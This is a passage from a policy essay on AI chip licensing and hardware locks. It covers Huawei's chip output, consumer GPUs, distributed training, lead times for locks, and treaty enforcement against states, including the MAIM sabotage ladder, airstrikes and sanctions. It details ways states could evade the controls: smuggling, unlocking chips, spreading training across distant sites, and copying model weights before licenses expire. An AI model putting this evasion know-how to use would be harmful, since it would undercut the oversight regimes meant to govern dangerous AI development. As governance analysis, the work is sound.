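Epoch AI expected Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has roughly half the computing power of an H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei's production for the year comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's production measured the same way.

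The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Chinese companies make little of it, so Huawei has relied on stockpiles and smuggled parts from South Korea. If it used only Chinese memory, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China made for it, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The company that manufactures Huawei's chips also can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Epoch's analysts expect Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

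Other analysts disagree about the size of the gap. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, calculated that Huawei's main manufacturer could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else. This doesn't contradict the lower estimate, because the processors also need memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. It must have started from a baseline other than 880,000 H100-equivalents, because a hundredfold increase on that would be 88 million, almost four times what Nvidia was due to ship in 2026.

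Even four percent of Nvidia's output is enough for a forbidden run. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips have slower memory and suit one stage of inference better than training. The other half provide roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three clusters of 145,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes an existing data center in Inner Mongolia that uses only Huawei chips, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, and projects that it will reach 141,000 by early 2028. If its chips could work together at 40 percent of top speed, the site could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about six months today, or in a little over three months after the expansion.

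That speed is optimistic for Huawei. Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for years when they could get them. At half the speed, the current site would need a year. There is some evidence that Huawei's chips can do at least part of the work. Reuters reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used them in training its V4 model. But Cunningham pointed out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" could mean the expensive first stage or the lighter work after it, and Huawei didn't specify which in its statement.

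Locks on American chips might also push buyers toward Huawei, as existing controls already have to some extent. Bernstein analysts, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years, partly because of American restrictions and partly because Beijing is pushing companies to buy Chinese chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up a rival's development and very loose ones are easy to evade.

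Huawei can already sell more chips than it can make, though, and more demand wouldn't get it the memory or better chipmaking machines that American controls restrict. So for the next few years, an off switch in Nvidia's chips would probably affect Huawei's sales less than its memory supply does. The effect could be stronger in countries that have a choice of suppliers, and after 2030, when Huawei hopes to make up for its less advanced factories by stacking layers of circuits. The scheme's members also have some influence over Huawei, even though it is outside the scheme, because it needs memory from their companies to make more than a small number of chips.

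### Consumer chips and distant sites

Most proposals leave out consumer chips, and the Chip Security Act excludes products that companies don't design or market for data centers. Gaming cards can still train models, though. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, from 2022, does the arithmetic typically used in training at about a sixth of the speed of an H100. To match 145,000 H100s, a state would need some 870,000 of these cards and almost 400 megawatts of power. The number needed would be higher in practice, because the cards have less than a third of the H100's memory and no comparable fast links. Such a cluster would be a poor way to do a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. But if training efficiency improved threefold a year, after three years about 32,000 cards could in principle do an equivalent run, and a state could buy that many much more easily without attracting attention.

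The weak links matter less if developers can train a model on groups of chips that communicate rarely. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The sites that trained one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Ansari also cites work that reduced the bandwidth needed for large-scale training a hundredfold.

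If the sites trained a model with 500 billion parameters for 38 minutes at a time, then waited 17 minutes for each exchange at 1 gigabyte a second, they would lose about 31 percent of their time. That loss would be tolerable to a developer evading a ban. But such a model would be 50 times larger than those Ansari describes, and less frequent exchanges may make training less effective as models grow. Krys and colleagues, the source for much of Ansari's account, thought it unclear whether the method could keep up with the frontier.

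Spreading training across distant sites doesn't help an owner whose chips need licenses, because each chip stops when its own license expires, wherever it is. Distributed training undermines limits on cluster size and satellite searches for large data centers more than it undermines licensing. It also makes leftover unlocked chips more useful, since a state could combine old servers, Huawei chips and gaming cards at dozens of sites without building one conspicuous cluster.

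Today's largest training runs still rely on big clusters of scarce chips. For these runs, the scholar Milton Mueller, whom Ansari quotes, goes too far in calling AI computing "just distributed computing", which nobody could govern without controlling computers in general. His view would be closer to the truth if dangerous models came to need only a few thousand ordinary processors.

### Lead times and Ansari's closing window

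Ansari uses the estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that a hardware lock would take 18 months to four years to develop, and adds their further estimate of four years for it to become sufficiently widespread. If a chipmaker began in January 2027, the dates would be:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Firmware lock ready, by Petrie's estimate | January 2028 |
| First chips with a hardware lock | July 2028 to January 2031 |
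| Hardware lock widespread | July 2032 to January 2035 |

AI developers are working to shorter deadlines. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It may miss that date, but if it doesn't, even the earliest hardware lock would arrive a few months later. Only the firmware version could be ready in time. Automated researchers might also find better training methods faster than people have. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, after three years 145 old H100s could do what takes 145,000 today.

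Deployment may take less than four years. If total computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and every chip sold has the lock, locked chips would provide 85 percent of it after two years. That would be enough for a regulator who mainly wants to control the largest clusters, but not for one who wants to stop any training run of a fixed size.

In April 2026 Ansari argued that the opportunity to introduce such locks was closing. A few companies in a few allied countries make nearly all advanced chips, so those countries' governments can require a lock. Ansari expected better training methods, training across distant sites, and new chip factories elsewhere to weaken that power. The opportunity ends around 2032 in the pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in the optimistic one. A lock that became widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035 would be too late in the pessimistic scenario but in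 time in the optimistic one.

Those years are scenarios, and Ansari doesn't derive them from data. Ansari's sources on Chinese chipmaking range from "generations behind" to near parity with recent Western designs. The later, more detailed estimates of Huawei's memory supply and chip performance support the less alarming view, at least until 2030. Based on manufacturing alone, the window may stay open longer than in the pessimistic scenario.

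Better training methods are the stronger reason to act quickly, because each year they reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous run. Huawei could make an agreement ineffective by producing enough chips for one such run, even if it still lagged behind Nvidia. Each year's delay also adds to the stock of unlocked chips, multiplying it by 2.6 between 2027 and 2028 if the assumed growth rate holds.

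### What each generation needs

Nvidia has introduced a new generation about every two years: Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. If chips stay in use for seven years or more, a regulator would have to support three or four generations from Nvidia at once, along with those of Google, Amazon and others.

Each chip generation needs its own keys, and the chipmaker and the license issuer have to guard the private keys for as long as any of those chips are in use. Ansari notes that when a security method built into a chip becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. If quantum computers made it possible to forge the signatures that a 2028 chip accepts, a firmware update could fix a lock in firmware, but not one whose keys and signature checks are built into the circuits.

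Firmware also needs repairs after the chip stops being profitable to its maker. A flaw discovered in 2034 might affect chips sold in 2028, and the chipmaker would have to write, test and sign a fix for a product it no longer sells. The signed integrity checks in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already leave out the Hopper generation. A law could require support for a fixed number of years, but it would also have to cover companies that go bankrupt or leave the business. To prepare for this, a company could deposit its designs and signing keys with a trusted body, but that body would become another target for thieves.

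Auditors of an embedded off-switch would have to check the layout and factory samples again for each chip generation, because engineers change the paths that the security blocks must control. Petrie thought outside researchers should also test the firmware, because chipmakers have an incentive to keep costs low and avoid disrupting their customers. For a similar reason, he didn't want chipmakers to decide who gets a license, though he suggested they could distribute licenses from their existing servers.

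All of this requires the chipmaker's cooperation for many years. Governments can demand it while they control chip sales, but a new government might drop the requirement, and the next generation of chips would have no lock. If the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, chips sold in the following two years would make up 85 percent of it. The older locked chips would still need licenses, so owners who had accepted the scheme would still bear its burdens when it no longer limited anyone else.

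## What licensing can do when a state refuses it

A regulator has power over a state's chips only while those chips need new licenses. If the state depends on such chips, the regulator can end a forbidden training run within days or weeks by refusing to renew their licenses. A state with enough unlocked or domestically made chips can ignore the refusal, and other governments then have to rely on persuasion, economic pressure or force.

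### From suspicion to the last license

Licensing stops a run only after someone suspects a violation, the license issuers decide to refuse new licenses, and the old ones run out. Suppose each chip uses seven-day licenses and its owner may hold one spare for each chip. A chip that renewed just before the refusal can run for 14 more days. If renewals are spread evenly across the week, the first chips stop after seven days, and a seventh of the cluster stops each day after that. An owner whose chips all renewed on the same day could get almost 14 days from every chip.

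The table shows how much work 100,000 H100s could still do at 40 percent of top speed, compared with three possible limits on a training run.

| License terms | Longest wait | Share of 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Share of 10²⁶ operations | Multiple of 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day, no spare | 1 day | 0.7% | 3% | 3.5 |
| Seven days, no spare | 7 days | 5% | 24% | 24 |
| Seven days, one spare | 14 days | 10% | 48% | 48 |
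| Thirty days, no spare | 30 days | 21% | 100% | 104 |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest limit, a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. The cluster in the table would pass the limit in about seven hours. With a 14-day wait, any cluster of more than about 2,000 H100s could pass it before its licenses ran out. Expiring licenses are too slow to enforce a limit this low, so someone has to check each run before it starts. The draft requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10²² operations.

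The decision takes time as well. Under the draft, a government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The treaty's executive council can then call for an inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Suppose the council takes a day to call for the inspection, the inspectors take two days, and the council takes another day to decide. The refusal comes on day 10, and the last licenses run out on day 24. In those 24 days the cluster could do 83 percent of a run of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer who started the run five days before the complaint would finish it.

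The issuers could save most of that time by withholding renewals as soon as they received a credible complaint, and investigating while the old licenses expired. An innocent owner would lose nothing if the investigators cleared the site within a week, because every chip would still have a spare license. If they needed ten days, about 43 percent of the chips would already have stopped. The spare license therefore protects lawful owners from false alarms, but it also gives a real violator another week.

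The draft's voting rules are a bigger obstacle. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Scher and colleagues want the council to be able to disable chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance. But if the suspected data center were in China or the United States, that country's government could veto the order. If the chips instead needed a license signed by both governments to keep running, the accuser could stop them by refusing to sign, without winning a vote.

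### Models that already exist

A halt doesn't affect a model that the state has already trained and copied. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The owner would have 14 days to copy it, and a connection of one gigabit per second can do that in a little over two hours.

Running the copy takes few chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the model. MIRI's draft lets owners keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, because few individuals own that many and smaller groups of chips are hard to find. An unmonitored group of 16 could therefore run the model, though only for a limited number of users. Scher and colleagues accept that if someone trains a model that is dangerous to run, controls would have to cover inference too and would become more invasive, which is one of their reasons for wanting to stop early.

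The owner can also save an unfinished model and move it to other chips. If the run in the example stopped at 83 percent, 5,000 unlocked H100s could complete the rest in about 100 days. A state with a small secret stock of chips would then need only enough of them to finish the run.

Model locking could make this harder. In the version that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, chips encrypt the model during training, and only authorized chips can decrypt and run it. If those chips also needed licenses, the state would be unable to use the model once they stopped. But the technique needs new secure hardware, for which they cite an estimate of one to five years, and it doesn't prevent the developer from misusing the model while the authorized chips still work.

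### Treaties with escalating penalties

In MIRI's draft, chip controls are one part of a larger system. Each member would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility, or to declare the facility that already housed it. Inspectors would monitor the chips continuously, using cameras, power measurements and any controls in the hardware. If the inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

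A member that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, lose some of its hardware or come under sanctions. If that failed, other members could restrict its trade, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft's last resort is "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A government taking such action would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory or try to change the regime.

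Any member could act on credible evidence without a prior vote, and the council would review the action afterwards. This avoids the veto when speed matters, but it also lets one government judge the evidence for its own attack. Because the council works by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

Licensing has a small part in the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues think that with today's chips, the only feasible alternative to destroying them is to gather them where inspectors can watch. They expect that chip controls able to withstand a state cheating in secret will take another two to five years to develop. They also list optional additions for a state that might leave the agreement openly. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. New chips could require continued approval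 from several governments. Or members could put important data centers in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

Scher and colleagues also discuss the objection that their plan leaves too many chips in existence. A state that abandoned the treaty could start a forbidden run quickly, but it might need a decade or more to rebuild if members had dismantled the chips and the factories. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to preserve today's uses of AI. A lock would add some delay without destroying anything, though perhaps only a few days if the state could unlock each chip quickly.

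Licensing plays a larger role in the "pause button" proposal. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect issuers to approve renewals automatically in normal conditions and to refuse them if, for example, a chip enters a forbidden country or is linked to a banned user. They acknowledge that the international body keeping the chip registry might have no formal power over states. It would raise an alarm, and governments and suppliers would impose penalties such as export controls and coordinated sanctions. This could work against a country that needs foreign suppliers, but the proposal is less useful against one that doesn't.

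### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that great powers would stick to a voluntary halt. They point out that armed forces want some of the capabilities a halt would forbid. They also argue that states will break a treaty unless they fear force, and that each side will suspect the other of secret work.

They propose to rely on a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Because every government expects this, none tries. The responses form a ladder:

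1. Spies collect information about the project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training run or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs hit the data center.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step is probably unnecessary. They believe this standoff already exists by default because large data centers are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get in.

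They intend chip licensing mainly for use against terrorists and small pariah states. They present it as a supplement to export controls, because it would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and they don't expect it to be perfectly secure. Against a great power they rely on the threat of sabotage, though they suggest that joint off-switches could make the standoff more stable.

Refusing to renew licenses would be a milder step than open sabotage, because it breaks nothing and the issuers can reverse it if they have made a mistake. It would also help them detect evasion. If satellites showed that a data center was still giving off as much heat after its last licenses should have expired, its owner had probably broken the lock or installed other chips. The remaining governments would then know they had to decide whether to take stronger measures.

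According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the standoff can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. The paper cites sabotage of the nuclear programs of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedents, though North Korea built its bomb anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if better surveillance and computer security made secret sabotage and cyberattacks impossible, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

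An off switch that both sides trusted would make that outcome less likely by giving them a step to take before launching missiles. But it shares a weakness with cyberattacks, because a state that can keep out hackers may also have the engineers to bypass the switch.

### Strikes on data centers

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, governments should be willing to destroy the data center with an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He reasoned that a nuclear war would leave survivors, whereas he expected superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, so a single exception would defeat the ban.

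The conclusion depends heavily on that expectation. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and they consider even that enough to justify a treaty enforced by military action as a last resort. A government that thought the risk much smaller, or thought one more training run would add little to it, would not have this reason to risk a nuclear exchange.

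A strike also requires accurate intelligence. From the outside, a cluster training a forbidden model can look much like one serving customers. A mistaken strike can kill people and start a war, whereas an owner mistakenly refused licenses loses some days of work. This is the best argument for trying licensing first, as long as the existing licenses would expire before the training run finished.

Past preventive attacks don't settle whether strikes would work on AI. MIRI's draft cites the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a case closer to the hardest one, where the target already has them. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program but didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government that held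 back then would probably find it harder to bomb a data center in a country that already had nuclear missiles.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when a state makes its own chips or has unlocked enough of them, because it can then finish a training run without a license. The state might still stop because it came to fear the technology, wanted something in return or gave in to economic pressure. If none of those worked in time, other states would have to accept the result or use force. Under MIRI's draft, they would have more steps to take before facing that choice, but they could still face it.

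### Pressure after a refusal

Suppliers can stop selling to a state that ignores the limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest withholding ASML's chipmaking machines, chip-design software and technical support. A cooperating government could put more pressure on a company in its own territory, for example by cutting off the company's electricity or internet connection.

Withholding new chips and spare parts works slowly. Even if a fifth of the chips failed each year, the highest rate that Meta's experience makes plausible, a state that started with 200,000 H100s would still have 160,000 after one year, more than the 145,000 it needs to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. Withholding firmware updates may not hurt the state either, since an update could repair the flaw that the state's engineers used to break the lock.

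The pressure would grow over several years as the state fell behind countries that kept buying new chips. Better training methods would let it do more with its old chips, however, so MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes training more efficient. A state outside the treaty could ignore the restriction, but it would have to make more of the discoveries itself.

Members could also refuse to rent computing power to users in the state, or to let them use AI models hosted abroad. MIRI's draft would at first allow monitored remote access, and mentions a ban as a possible next step. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that states that sign get technical help in managing their AI systems, while export controls limit other states' access to the best hardware.

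Sanctions have a mixed record against nuclear programs. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and kept its weapons despite UN sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, but this came nine years after the first UN sanctions, and the limits did not last. A training run takes months, so sanctions are more likely to deter a government that values its foreign trade from starting a run than to stop one in progress.

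### Whether a shutdown would count as an attack

Refusing to renew the chips' licenses sends no harmful signal to the chips, so a lawyer might compare it to a trade embargo, while a command that shut the chips off would look more like a cyberattack. No government has yet stopped another's data centers by either method, so nobody knows how the target state would respond.

A state whose chips were disabled would probably judge the shutdown by its effects. If its hospitals, banks and armed forces all used licensed chips, a mass shutdown could kill people and weaken its defenses within days. Its leaders might suspect an invasion was coming. Economic measures can lead to war even when they damage nothing directly. In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets and in effect cut off Japan's oil, which helped persuade Japan's leaders to go to war that December.

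Under MIRI's draft, members would agree in advance that protective actions within its rules are not acts of aggression, which is meant to prevent retaliation. Members might break that promise in a crisis, and a state that never joined would not have made it. The draft is also unclear about whether refusing a license would count as a protective action or an ordinary penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues advise rivals to explain their escalation ladders to each other beforehand so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. Governments could similarly publish the grounds for refusing a license and the steps for restoring one.

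The 14-day wait lets a forbidden training run continue, but it also gives diplomats time to work. If two rivals could shut off each other's chips instantly and permanently, each might be tempted to act first in a crisis. With expiring licenses, the target would have at least a week to object, admit inspectors or refuse the other side's licenses in return.

The issuers could also refuse licenses to only one data center. If a state had a million licensed chips and inspectors suspected a cluster of 145,000, the other 855,000 could keep working. The state might then move the training run to those chips, and the issuers would have to decide whether to stop more of them. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement to be political, and found no detailed design for sharing the decision among several independent countries.

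### Members, leavers and outsiders

The effect of a refusal depends on where the state got its chips and what it agreed to.

| State | Effect of refusing licenses |
|---|---|
| A member that cheats on declared, locked chips | The run stops when the licenses expire, unless the state can unlock the chips |
| A member that cheats on hidden, unlocked chips | Its lawful data centers stop, but the forbidden run continues |
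| A member that leaves and keeps its locked chips | The chips stop until its engineers unlock them |
| A state that never joined | Only the locked chips that it bought or smuggled stop |

Licensing works best on the first state because inspectors know where its chips are, it has accepted the rules, and it may want to return to good standing. For the second state, withholding licenses is only a penalty. It might persuade the government to give up its secret project, but it also punishes hospitals and businesses that had no part in the project.

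A state that leaves the agreement is harder to deal with. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A government that wants to race for superintelligence has little reason to comply. In January 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. With seven-day licenses, the other members would not need the departing state's cooperation, because they could stop renewing its licenses as soon as it announced its decision. Its engineers would then have to unlock the chips before it could use them, which might not take long if they had started in secret.

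States that never joined have no duty to accept inspections or give notice. Members can refuse to sell them chips, but have to negotiate over any chips those states already own or can make. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next-closest country would probably catch up with the frontier in a couple of years. The researchers expect most governments to join under pressure from the two powers, or in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members would have about a couple of years to win over the others before having to choose between accepting another country's training run and stopping it by force.
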